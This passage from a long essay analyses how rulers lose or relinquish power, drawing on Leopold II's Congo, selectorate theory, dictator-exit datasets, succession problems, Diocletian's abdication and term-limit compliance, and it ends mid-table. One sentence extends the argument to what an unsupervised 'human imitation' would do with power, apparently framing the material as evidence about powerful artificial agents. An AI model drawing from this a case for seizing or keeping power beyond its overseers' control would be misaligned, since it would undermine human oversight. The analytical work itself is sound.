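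Leopold responded by appointing a commission of inquiry made up of three lawyers, one Belgian, one Italian and one Swiss. It took several hundred statements in 1904 and 1905. Leopold may have expected the commission to clear him. Its report praised some of the state's achievements but confirmed the hostage-taking, the excessive forced labour and the killings by armed guards. Because he had chosen the commissioners himself, it was hard for him to dismiss them as jealous foreigners. The government published the report without the witnesses' statements.

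Historians disagree about how many people died, and their estimates of the fall in population range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Nobody had counted the population in 1885, and the highest estimate assumes that it halved before the first usable count in the 1920s. Many people died of disease and hunger, which forced labour and flight made worse, and fewer children were born. When Bueno de Mesquita says that as many as ten million "may have been killed", he takes the highest estimate and treats the whole decline as killing.

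Edmund Morel, who worked for a shipping company, had noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying little except weapons. He concluded that the Congolese were working without pay, and in 1904 he helped found an association to campaign against the regime. The British and American governments put pressure on Leopold, and after the commission's report more Belgian politicians demanded that Belgium take over the colony. Leopold bargained for as long as he could, and he had most of the state's archives burned before the takeover. Belgium annexed the Congo in November 1908, assumed its debts and promised him 50 million francs in gratitude.

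Leopold's exit from the Congo counts as removal, although he was paid very well for it. The external checks took 23 years to work, and his rule was ended by the Belgian parliament, which had not constrained him in the Congo.

### Selectorate theory

Bueno de Mesquita explains the two reigns with selectorate theory, which he developed with three other political scientists. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler and some chance of sharing in the rewards of power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The theory assumes that all rulers want to keep power and to control as much money as possible.

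Suppose a country has a million people and its ruler has a million coins a year to spend. He can divide the money among the members of his winning coalition, or he can spend it all on clean water, which is worth 10 coins a year to each inhabitant.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of the water to each supporter | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 coins | 10 coins | Cash |
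| 100,000 | 10 coins | 10 coins | No difference |
| 500,000 | 2 coins | 10 coins | Water |

In every row, the water is worth ten million coins to the country, ten times what it costs. A ruler who needs only 100 people will still hand out cash, even if he is no greedier than one who needs half the population.

He may not have to hand out much of the money. Suppose he chose his 100 supporters from 10,000 eligible people. If one of them helps a rival take power, the rival will also need only 100 supporters, so the defector has about a 1% chance of a permanent place. A 1% chance of 10,000 coins is worth 100 coins. Ignoring any one-off bribe for changing sides, the ruler can therefore keep his supporters by paying each of them slightly more than 100 coins, and take almost 990,000 for himself. The ruler who needs 500,000 people can't do this. Any competent rival would also give his supporters clean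 water, so he has to spend nearly all the money, and spend it well, to keep them.

In the Congo, Leopold needed the officers and agents who collected the rubber, whom he paid partly by commission. The Congolese had no say in whether he stayed, so he had no political reason to spend anything on them. In Belgium, the cabinets he worked with needed voters' support. The theory also predicts that a ruler who can choose his own institutions will make the winning coalition as small as possible, and Leopold did so as soon as he could.

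The Belgian half of the explanation fits less well. Early in Leopold's reign, only about 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, so a majority of voters was little more than 1% of the population. Most of the workers who gained from the reforms of the 1880s could not vote, and they won concessions by striking and rioting. Leopold had inherited his throne for life, so losing an election would have removed his ministers but not him. Parliament's power to refuse him money and laws may explain his behaviour better than his need for supporters.

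### Race, distance and profit

Leopold's two reigns differed in much more than the size of the winning coalition, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. He was white like the Belgians and lived among them, but he knew the Congolese only through reports. A colony was also supposed to make money for its owner, which nobody expected of Belgium. The two reigns also affected each other, because part of Leopold's good reputation in Belgium came from monuments and public buildings he funded with profits from the Congo.

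Bueno de Mesquita answers the objection about race by pointing to Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965 and ruled for 32 years. Mobutu was Congolese, relied on a small group of supporters, and stole so much that his government became a standard example of kleptocracy. His rule shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without being a racist foreigner. Racism may still have influenced Leopold, however, and Mobutu's crimes, though serious, were on a much smaller scale.

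The French colony across the river is harder for the theory to explain. France was a democracy with a large electorate, but from 1899 it gave most of the territory to concession companies on Leopold's model, and their agents also took hostages and used forced labour to get rubber. Bueno de Mesquita says governments at home restrained other colonial powers at least modestly. That may be true, but the people collecting the rubber were not French voters. A large winning coalition protects the people in it, but can leave everyone else almost as exposed to abuse as they would be under a single owner. Washington treated Congress and the people he enslaved differently for a similar reason.

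In selectorate theory, a ruler's character can also matter. A ruler with a small coalition has money left over after paying his supporters, and he may spend it on a palace or on schools. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats who cared about the public, and thinks Mao and Castro did too but had terrible ideas. If this is right, personal differences between rulers should matter most where the ruler needs the fewest supporters.

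### Leaders who died in office

Leopold's case lets us compare the same person in two positions. To find out how much the person matters, researchers need cases where the ruler changes but the country's circumstances don't. Ordinary changes of leader don't isolate the ruler's effect, because a recession can bring down a government, and the recovery may then look like the new leader's achievement.

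Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough economic data. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

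New leaders might be better or worse than the old ones, so Jones and Olken measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. They squared each change, divided it by the value expected from that country's normal ups and downs, and averaged the results. If leaders made no difference, this average would be about 1.

| Leaders who died | Deaths | Average | Probability of a result at least this high if leaders made no difference |
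|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 5.7% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 1.9% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% |

A second test, which ranked each change against other periods in the same country, gave stronger evidence for the whole group (1.7%). The effect disappeared when Jones and Olken moved the dates five or six years earlier as a check. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than roughly five leaders in six, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and 2.1 points among autocrats. The effect was strongest where the autocrat had the fewest limits. It was very clear in the nine autocracies without political parties and undetectable in the 15 that had them.

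These are small groups, and 22 democrats are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Other researchers disagree about whether autocrats affect growth more than democrats do. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) shuffled the order of leaders within each country a thousand times, keeping the length of each leader's time in office. The real order explained growth better than all but three of the shuffled ones. They attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to differences between leaders, and find larger effects in autocracies. But in *Leader value added*, Easterly and Pennings (2025) estimated each leader's contribution separately and found that autocrats were not much more likely than democrats to stand out as good or bad. Few leaders of either kind stood out clearly, so we may know that leaders affect growth but be unable to tell which ones were good for it.

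### Person and position

Economic growth is a poor measure of how decently someone uses power. An autocrat can preside over rapid growth while torturing his opponents. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died. The 24% therefore does not measure how much of a ruler's cruelty or restraint comes from character.

No single percentage could be right anyway, because how much the person matters depends on the position. Different people will behave fairly similarly in office if ministers, courts and voters can stop them, but when nobody can, the ruler's own wishes and beliefs decide much more. The position still matters then, because it makes private rewards cheaper than good government. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) finds that autocracies grow more slowly than democracies mainly when one person or a small elite holds the power,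 while autocracies with stronger institutions do about as well as democracies. Rulers with few limits therefore seem to produce more varied results, and worse ones on average.

Leopold fits this pattern. He was the same man in both reigns, so the difference between them came mostly from his position. But we can't conclude that anyone else would have done the same in the Congo, because most people would never have spent years trying to acquire a colony of their own. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the owner of the Congo was closer to the real Leopold, because there he could choose how to rule.

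Leopold's public record in Belgium would have been a very poor guide to what he did in the Congo. His complaints about the constitution and his long search for a colony would have been better guides, because they showed what he wanted to do if nobody could stop him. Similarly, if a person has only ever held power under supervision, their record may be a poor guide to what a human imitation of them would do if it didn't need supporters.

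## Death, succession and armed rivals as limits on rulers

A parliament took the Congo from Leopold II. Most rulers with comparable power answered to no parliament, and few chose to leave. The rest ruled until they died or until soldiers, colleagues, crowds or foreign armies forced them out.

### How rulers lose power

Much of the research on these limits uses Archigos, a dataset of rulers. The version that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza describe in *Introducing Archigos* covers 3,025 periods in office in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. For each country it identifies the person who actually exercised power, so Rafael Trujillo counts as ruler of the Dominican Republic even while another man was formally president.

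Archigos classifies an exit as regular if it followed the country's own rules or conventions, as when a leader retires, reaches a term limit or loses an election. An exit is irregular if it broke those rules, usually through force or the threat of it. Excluding leaders who were still in office and three whose exit is unknown, 69% left regularly, 20% left irregularly, 6% died naturally, 2% retired because of ill health, and foreign states deposed 3%.

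These percentages include every prime minister who lost an election, so they are a poor guide to dictators. The regular category also mixes very different exits, since it could include both a dictator who wanted to retire and one whose party quietly told him to go. *Regular Turnover Details* is a dataset built to address the criticism that Archigos concentrates on violent exits and gives an incomplete picture of the rest.

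Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* covers only dictators. He found 316 who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a category that excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell. About two thirds of all dictators in the period lost power nonconstitutionally, and the last column of the table is a rough estimate based on that share.

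| How the dictator fell | Number | Share of nonconstitutional exits | Rough share of all exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% | 45% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | 7% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | 7% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | 4% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | 4% |

Insiders overthrew probably a little under half of all dictators; the 68% is their share of a smaller group. Svolik calls all 205 of these removals coups because he uses the word for any forced removal by members of the regime, including the Soviet leadership's removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as well as the soldiers' overthrow of Nkrumah.

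Archigos gives almost the same result. It has details of 501 forced removals after 1918, and soldiers, other officials or rivals within a junta were responsible for 334 of them (67%). The two datasets share many cases, so the agreement mainly confirms that different researchers classified them similarly.

Coups have become less common since the Cold War, and the share of autocrats who fell to mass revolts rose from 4% to 12%, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, point to changes in Western foreign policy and to the decline of military governments, which made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% when they wrote.

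The pattern is also different for long-serving dictators. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied 181 authoritarian leaders who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and only 10% to coups. In regimes where one man had concentrated power, 40% of the long-serving rulers died in office, and half of those aged 65 or over did.

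### Why allies let a ruler become too strong

Svolik's "ruling coalition" is the generals, officials and party leaders who support a dictator, much the same people as the winning coalition in selectorate theory. Svolik asks what stops the dictator from taking their share of power. They can't sue him because no court is independent of him, so their only real protection is the threat to overthrow him.

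The threat of a coup may not stop a ruler who takes power gradually. Plotters who fail usually lose their freedom or their lives, so a small loss of influence isn't worth the risk. As a simplified illustration, suppose an ally's position is worth 10 to him and loses 1 each time the ruler takes control of another ministry or regiment. After the first loss, a successful coup would gain him back only 1, while a failed one would lose him the remaining 9. Each takeover also makes the ruler harder to overthrow.

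| Gains by the ruler | Value of staying loyal | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of attempting a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 85% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 70% | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 55% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 40% | 4 |

In every row, staying loyal is worth more than attempting a coup, so an ally who believes each loss will be the last never rebels and ends up with 6. If he had known after the first loss that three more would follow, he would have done better to rebel immediately, because 8.5 is more than 6. He would also have gained by rebelling after the second loss, but not after the third, even if he knew that one more was coming.

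Secrecy therefore helps the ruler by making the pattern hard for his allies to see. A general who has lost one regiment may not know that the ruler has also been replacing police chiefs. Svolik argues that the regular meetings and formal rules of a politburo or ruling council help the allies exchange information and notice when the ruler breaks the agreement. But Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such bodies work only while the allies could still overthrow him. When Pinochet's fellow commanders refused him emergency powers in 1988, they had both a formal share in government and their own forces.

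Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the ruler's allies can still threaten him, and "established" once they can't. He expects established dictators to be rare, because a ruler has to succeed in several power grabs in a row to become one. Stalin and Mao both became established dictators. Historians describe Mao as listening to other interests in the government before 1958 and overriding them later.

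If Svolik is right, coups should become less likely the longer a ruler lasts, and they do. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out that colleagues removed two of the Soviet Union's less durable leaders, Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine. Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, who ruled longest, died in office. But this pattern could also appear if no ruler gained power over time, because weak or disliked rulers fall early and those who remain after twenty years are mostly the ones who were safe from the beginning. Brezhnev may have lasted because he left other officials alone. The histories of Stalin and Mao are better evidence for the model, since each visibly gained power over colleagues who had once been able to resist him.

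The way a ruler took power also affects his risk of removal. In the Archigos data, leaders who came to power irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly. *Replication Data for*, Sudduth's study of how dictators rise and fall, describes an exception for leaders who use a strong and loyal coalition to overthrow a whole regime, not just its leader. Doing so shows potential rivals how strong they are, and they may be safer afterwards. This fits the durability of the revolutionary governments that Levitsky and Way studied.

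### When a dictator dies

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but a dictator's death usually changes less than his opponents hope. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) summarises Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's study of all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
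| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the interests of the people around the ruler, who supported him to the end and owe their positions to the regime. They would risk a great deal by fighting over the succession. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years in power, the constitution named the chairman of the Senate as interim president, but the prime minister took the job without a visible struggle.

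The comparison exaggerates the calming effect of a natural death. A dictator is more likely to die peacefully in office if his regime is already stable, while a coup or revolt is a sign that it isn't. The 32% figure probably also includes many of the coups that removed the rulers. Regimes without a strong party or a politically active army to manage the succession collapsed in 22% of cases when the ruler died, compared with 6% for other regimes.

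Assassinations of autocrats, by contrast, seem to lead on average to lasting moves towards democracy. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, found this by comparing successful attempts on leaders' lives with failed ones, because luck often decides whether a bullet or bomb kills its target. Part of the difference between successful and failed attempts could come from rulers who survived and then became more repressive.

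Death limits how long one person can rule, which is valuable even though it often leaves the system intact. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially if he had ruled alone for at least twenty years. Some of this may be a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of a long rule. But democracy followed within a year in only 24% of cases where the ruler had lasted twenty years or more, compared with 48% where he had left sooner. A long-serving ruler has often destroyed the parties and courts that could have governed after him.

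### The difficulty of naming an heir

Naming an heir could make the transition after a dictator's death safer, but it is dangerous for the dictator, as the economist Gordon Tullock explained in *Autocracy* (1987). The heir gains power if the ruler dies or falls, and officials who expect the heir to take over start doing him favours. The ruler has therefore created a rival with a motive to remove him and a following. If the ruler names nobody, his supporters have to worry about a violent struggle when he dies, and some may act before it starts.

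Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to avoid both dangers. In March 2019 he handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but remained the powerful chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that job and arrested some of his key allies. Ahidjo had made much the same mistake in Cameroon forty years earlier. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think Vladimir Putin may have seen Nazarbayev's arrangement as a model for his own retirement until it failed.

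Tullock thought hereditary succession partly solved the problem. A son is usually much younger than his father, so he can wait for the throne, whereas a brother of about the same age may never rule unless he seizes power. Hereditary succession also lets everyone know in advance whom to support.

European monarchies allow a large test of this idea because their succession rules differed. Under primogeniture the eldest son inherited, while elsewhere nobles elected the king or the throne passed to a brother. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that rivals deposed fewer monarchs in states with primogeniture. In later work with Jørgen Møller, they found that a monarch's natural death substantially increased the risk of civil war, but that primogeniture reduced this risk.

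Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, so it may not have caused all of the difference. But this is a weaker explanation for the result on civil wars, because the timing of a king's natural death has little to do with how secure he is. The civil war result also suggests that the calm successions Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found after 1946 are not typical of all history. Parties and bureaucracies may now provide some of the stability that an agreed heir provided in the Middle Ages.

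Some modern dictators also choose their sons as successors. Hafez al-Assad of Syria groomed his eldest son, Basil, until Basil died in a car accident in 1994. Hafez then called home another son, Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and spent his last years removing anyone who might challenge Bashar. Bashar became president in July 2000 and ruled until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

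Ruling parties often prevent dictators from passing power to their sons. After the Second World War, there were 22 cases outside monarchies in which a dictator might have done so. In seven, the ruler had come before the party, and five of those rulers groomed sons, all of whom took office. In the other 15, the party was older than the ruler, and only three rulers installed a son. Ambitious party members have the same reason to oppose a family succession as to oppose a president who overstays his term limit.

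### The danger of leaving office

A ruler's fate after leaving power depends heavily on how he left. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) recorded what happened to leaders in the year after they lost power, for cases from 1919 to 2003.

| Fate within a year | Regular exit | Irregular exit |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 92% | 20% |
| Exile, prison or death | 8% | 80% |

The 80% consists of 41% who went into exile, 22% who went to prison and 18% who were killed by their opponents, which add up to 81% because of rounding. In Haiti, 64% of all former leaders in the Archigos data suffered one of these punishments. In 1915, a mob dragged one Haitian president out of the French legation and tore him to pieces.

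Fear of punishment can keep a ruler in office even if he would prefer to retire. Suppose he values a peaceful retirement at 10, staying in power at 8 and prison at 0. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that his successor will imprison him, retirement is worth only 7 to him, so he stays, just as a man who loves power would.

Rulers who have committed serious crimes have the most reason for this fear, and staying in power gives them time to commit more. But Goemans's figures don't show that a dictator could reduce his risk from 80% to 8% by leaving voluntarily, because most of the people who left regularly were ordinary politicians with little to be punished for. The figures also cover only the first year after a leader leaves office. Archigos records no punishment for Pinochet, but British police arrested him in London in 1998, more than eight years after he had left the presidency.

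Immunity, which Sulla and Djibo both had, reduces this danger but lets a ruler escape justice. Goemans and colleagues looked at 56 transitions to democracy since 1974 and found that most of the previous rulers went unpunished. The new democracies were slightly more likely to fail where the old ruler had been punished. With so few cases, the difference could easily reflect how bitter the earlier conflict was rather than the effect of the punishment.

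The threat of a coup can also make a ruler behave worse. In 1978, after Idi Amin had purged his inner circle in Uganda, some of his best regiments revolted. He crushed the revolt and sent troops into Tanzania after the survivors who had fled there. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers, apparently mutineers whom Amin's men had executed and left to look like battle casualties. Tanzania counter-attacked and overthrew Amin in 1979.

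Goemans argues that leaders who fear violent removal have a special reason to gamble like this, because a war lets them send suspect officers to the front. In his data, leaders who started an international conflict faced a lower risk of irregular removal, while defeat increased it. He acknowledges that the lower risk may partly reflect when leaders chose to fight. If his argument is right, a coup threat strong enough to restrain a ruler at home may also encourage him to attack his neighbours.

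### Diocletian's abdication

The Roman emperor Diocletian gave up power despite these dangers. He became emperor in 284, after fifty years in which most emperors had died violently. In 286 he made another general, Maximian, his co-emperor, and in 293 they added two junior emperors, Constantius and Galerius, who were to succeed them. On 1 May 305, after a serious illness, Diocletian resigned in front of his troops near Nicomedia, in what is now Turkey. Maximian reluctantly resigned in Milan on the same day.

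Diocletian seems to have planned his abdication. He and his co-emperor resigned simultaneously, and he had built a huge retirement palace on the Adriatic coast. The Christian writer Lactantius claimed that Galerius had bullied Diocletian into leaving, but Lactantius had good reason to hate both men, who had started the empire's worst persecution of Christians two years earlier. Diocletian's conduct in 308 is stronger evidence that he was willing to give up power. The succession had broken down and his former colleagues asked him to return, but he stayed retired. According to a later Roman writer, he told them that they would not ask if they could see the vegetables he was growing, though the remark may be invented.

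Diocletian had passed over Constantius's son Constantine and Maximian's son Maxentius when he and his colleagues chose the next junior emperors. Within eighteen months, soldiers had proclaimed both sons emperor, and Maximian had come out of retirement to help Maxentius. Years of civil war followed. Diocletian no longer had an army, so when one of the new emperors banished Diocletian's daughter Valeria, Diocletian could only plead for her release. The emperor refused, and another emperor later had her killed.

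Diocletian is one of the clearest cases of an absolute ruler giving up power by choice, though illness may have influenced him. His retirement also shows why others didn't follow his example, since he could no longer protect his family or his political settlement. His later restraint did not undo the persecution he had begun.

### How much turnover is left for choice

Nonconstitutional removals account for about two thirds of modern dictators' exits between 1946 and 2008. The 79 natural deaths, counted over a period four years longer, add roughly another sixth. The remaining sixth includes lost elections, term limits and successions arranged by a ruling party, so the share who left by choice must be well below a sixth. This is consistent with the different African counts, in which 5% to 8% of rulers retired or resigned.

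As with the African founders, many rulers were removed so early that we can't tell whether they would eventually have retired. The median dictator lasted about three and a half years. Rulers who lasted at least twenty years had more time to choose retirement, but death, revolts and coups account for 65% of their exits. The remaining 35% includes civil wars, foreign invasions and lost elections as well as resignations. Some of those resignations were forced, which is how Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe that of José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola in 2017. So even among these rulers, probably far fewer than a third left by choice.

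Whole regimes also seem to have given up power by choice in only a minority of cases. *Democracy by Mistake (2020)* examines every democratisation since 1800 and concludes that theories in which rulers deliberately share or surrender power can help explain up to about a third of them. Many of those rulers were trying to prevent a revolution, so they too were responding to an external check. Among individual dictators since 1946, about five in six left power through death or force, and probably fewer than one in ten left by free choice.

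## What the cases have in common and whether they yield a base rate

Some groups of rulers gave up power far more often than others. Nearly all the early Roman dictators resigned, about half of the term-limited presidents outside the strongest democracies left without trying to stay, and probably fewer than one in ten modern dictators left by choice. An average of these rates would not describe any real group, so it is more useful to ask why they differ.

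### Comparing the groups

Cassani and Tomini (2023), in *Time to go*, listed all 49 occasions up to the end of 2021 when a president in sub-Saharan Africa was about to finish the last term the constitution allowed. The president complied with the limit in 25 cases, tried to stay and failed in nine, and stayed in the other 15.

| Group | Cases | Who is included | Limits on the holder | Left without trying to stay | Removed or died |
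|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictators before 202 BC | 85 | Every known dictatorship | Narrow task, short command, other magistrates still in office | Nearly all | About 4% |
| Presidents at term limits since 1875 | 352 | Those who reached the limit | Fixed date, institutions of varying strength | 75% | Outside the count |
| Presidents at term limits, 2000–2018, except in the strongest democracies | About 120 | Those who reached the limit | Fixed date, often weak courts | About half | Outside the count |
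| Presidents at term limits in sub-Saharan Africa, 1997–2021 | 49 | Those about to reach the limit | Fixed date, often weak courts | 51% | Outside the count |
| Juntas, 1989–2017 | 32 | Cases in one study of coups | The rest of the army, foreign donors | About half withdrew | No figure |
| First leaders of African states | 37 | States independent between 1956 and 1968 | Few, mainly the army | 8% retired | 78% |
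| Dictators, 1946–2008 | Roughly 470 | Those who lost power | Few, mainly their own allies | Probably under 10% | About 83% |

The table omits Washington, Leopold II and the revolutionary generals because they are individual cases picked for their interest, and a percentage calculated from them would not be meaningful.

The percentages don't all measure the same thing. A president at a term limit faces a choice on a known date, and the term-limit figure leaves out presidents who died or lost power before then. Most of the African founders had no such date, so the 8% is the share who retired at any point in their careers. Among those who lasted at least twenty years, the share rises to a third.

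### What went with leaving

Rulers left more often when they knew in advance that their power would end. A fixed end gives opponents a definite rule to enforce. Versteeg and colleagues point out that anyone can tell when a president's time is up, while violations of vaguer rules are easier to deny. China's government routinely violates its constitution's free-speech clause without amending that clause, but it amended the term limit before Xi Jinping reached it.

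A ruler's time in power can also end when a task is complete. In NewsDay's analysis of 333 exits by African leaders, 44 left peacefully at the end of a transitional mandate, more than twice as many as resigned voluntarily. These interim leaders resemble the Roman dictators, since other people usually choose them for a short job and expect them to leave. But the analysis leaves out interim leaders who refused to go, so we can't use it to calculate how often interim leaders give up power.

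A fixed end to a ruler's power is weak protection if nobody can enforce it. Cassani and Tomini found that term limits held in about 88% of the African cases in democracies and 48% of those in autocracies, counting cases where the president tried to stay and failed. Undemocratic institutions can also enforce the limit. In Tanzania and Mozambique, ruling parties with a history of one-party rule were used to settling the succession collectively, and their presidents left on time. Grothe and Vaughan report that in Indonesia, powerful members of President Joko Widodo's coalition prevented him from seeking a third term in 2024.

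Safety after leaving also seems to matter. Baturo (2010), in *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy*, argues that whether a president leaves depends on how valuable the office is, especially where the state is large and corrupt, and on his chance of keeping his assets and immunity afterwards. A young president has longer to worry about this. The Mail & Guardian observed that Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of Congo was 46 after seventeen years in power, so later presidents would have decades to go back on any deal. He left in January 2019, two years after his last term should have ended.

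Roman dictators and Washington gained honour by leaving, and the prospect of honour may also improve how a ruler behaves before leaving. Carbone and Cassani compared African presidents' first and second terms and found that a term limit can improve the rule of law, especially how the courts work. They suggest that presidents who can't run again care more about their legacy and their future after office. But a president who fears prosecution also has a selfish reason to want fair courts, so it's hard to tell whether the motive is honour or safety.

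Rulers also leave more easily when they can satisfy their ambition elsewhere or later. A Roman dictator could go on to hold other offices. The legal scholars Dixon and Landau argue that in many countries a ban on consecutive terms works better than a permanent ban, which presidents have overwhelming incentives to evade. Chile bans consecutive terms, and Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera each left on time, won the presidency again four years later, and left on time again. But a similar rule let Vladimir Putin hand the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008 and later take it back. So presidents may leave on time more often under such rules partly because they give up less.

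The early Roman dictators had all five advantages: a fixed term, rival institutions, reasonable safety, honour and further careers. Francia and Mao had almost none of them. These advantages tend to occur together, so we can't easily tell which ones matter.

Cassani and Tomini tried to separate six possible causes of compliance by looking for combinations that reliably went with it. No single condition was necessary. The most common combination, which covered about 45% of the cases of compliance, was a president who had come to power through an election in a country where a term limit had already held. Six conditions that can each be present or absent have 64 combinations, but there were only 49 cases. The results are useful suggestions, but a few different cases could have changed them.

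Predictions made in advance are a better test. Posner and Young compared 18 African presidents who reached term limits between 1990 and 2005. Nine of them tried to stay in office.

| Median for each group | Tried to stay | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Winning margin in the last election | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| Age when the second term ended | 60 | 66 |
| Foreign aid as a share of GDP | 7.3% | 12.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but in 2007 Posner and Young named presidents whose later choices would test whether the patterns held. The predictions based on popularity and aid did well. Paul Kagame of Rwanda, who had won by a huge margin, stayed. So did Paul Biya of Cameroon and Denis Sassou-Nguesso of Congo-Brazzaville, whose oil-producing countries received little aid. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Ahmad Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone, whose countries depended heavily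 on aid, left. The predictions based on age did badly. They suggested that Biya and Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal would be relatively willing to leave, but both tried to stay.

Popularity and aid affect how easily a president can stay in power, while age is thought to affect how much he wants to. These few cases therefore fit the view that opportunity matters more than desire, though the presidents differed in many other ways.

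### Why the percentages mislead

Most rulers wanted power, and no country seems to have given supreme authority to people chosen at random. Ancient Athens chose most of its officials by lot, but gave each little power, usually for only a year. Caretakers may be the closest modern equivalent. Catherine Samba-Panza, for example, led the Central African Republic through a transition and then stepped aside, although the rules barred her from running in the next election. Less ambitious people might give up power more often than the rulers in the table did. But they might also do worse in some ways, since successful politicians have usually had practice at compromising and losing.

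Complete lists avoid the bias towards rulers who became famous for leaving, but they can still contain legends. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* reports a historian's judgment that many of the 20 or so dictatorships recorded before 367 BC may not be authentic. Of the five dictatorships attributed to the general Camillus, only the first has a serious claim to be historical. Dropping all 20 would change the share of Roman dictators who tried to stay too long only from one in 85 to one in 65.

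Deterrence makes a much bigger difference. Posner and Young report that all 18 of their presidents heard strong calls from supporters to stay, and count nine as complying with term limits. But three of those nine, Daniel arap Moi of Kenya, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique and Benjamin Mkapa of Tanzania, made initial moves towards a third term and stopped when powerful opponents appeared. A fourth, Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, had also wanted to stay. Adding these four to the nine who tried to stay raises the share who seem to have wanted more time from half to at least 13 of the 18 (72%).

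Counts of how rulers left power exclude rulers who are still in office. Grothe and Vaughan list 18 current presidents who became some of the world's longest-serving leaders partly by evading term limits. By July 2026, 12 of them had been in office for more than twenty years, including Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea (47 years). Leaving out sitting rulers makes rulers in general look more willing to retire than they are.

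Some current cases are also hard to classify. In July 2026, Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe signed an amendment that lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. ICIR's *Around Africa, elections have become too inconvenient* reports that this will keep him in office two years past his 2028 limit. But under the rules Versteeg and colleagues used for Xi, he would not enter the count until 2028, because he could still leave on time.

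A president who abolishes a term limit can also be missing from later counts. Suppose we watch two countries with ten-year limits for forty years. In one, four presidents in a row leave on time. In the other, the first president abolishes the limit and stays. We would record one attempt to stay in five cases, or 20%, although half the countries had lost their term limits.

This may explain a disagreement about whether compliance with term limits in Africa is improving. Cassani and Tomini found that compliance rose from 43% of cases between 1997 and 2010 to 62% between 2011 and 2021. Yet *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, describes growing evasion since 2015, after a period of better compliance, and counts 14 countries whose leaders had stayed for more than two terms by evading limits. Both could be right, because Biya and Yoweri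 Museveni had abolished their limits years earlier, so they still appear in a count of current leaders but add no new cases of evasion.

Finally, the cases influence one another. A dictator who resigned in 300 BC was following dozens of predecessors, and his example made the next resignation more likely. Statisticians can allow for this by converting *n* related cases into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two cases. Nobody knows the correlation for Rome, but if it was only 0.1, the 85 dictatorships would be equivalent to about nine independent cases.

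None of the 85 dictators seized the state. If these were 85 independent cases, that would rule out a true seizure rate above about 3.5% at the 95% confidence level, but if there were only nine independent cases, it would rule out only rates above about 28%. The Roman record is still good evidence about Rome, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if another society created the same office.

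### The same rate can lead to very different predictions

Even with an accurate rate for a single choice, we would not know how often the same person would give up power repeatedly. One example of a single-choice rate is the 26% of expiry dates at which Versteeg and colleagues recorded an attempt to stay in office, which is also close to the best estimate for presidents who actually reached their term limits.

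Suppose every president has a 26% chance of trying to stay each time, whatever happened before. The chance of complying once is then 74%, and the chance of complying ten times in a row is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%.

Now suppose that half of all presidents would never try to stay, while the other half would try 51% of the time. The rate for a first choice is still about 26%, which is half of 51%. But a president chosen at random now has about a 50% chance of complying all ten times, because the half who never try always comply and almost all the others try at least once in ten choices.

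| Consecutive choices | Chance of complying every time if all presidents are alike | Chance if half would never try to stay |
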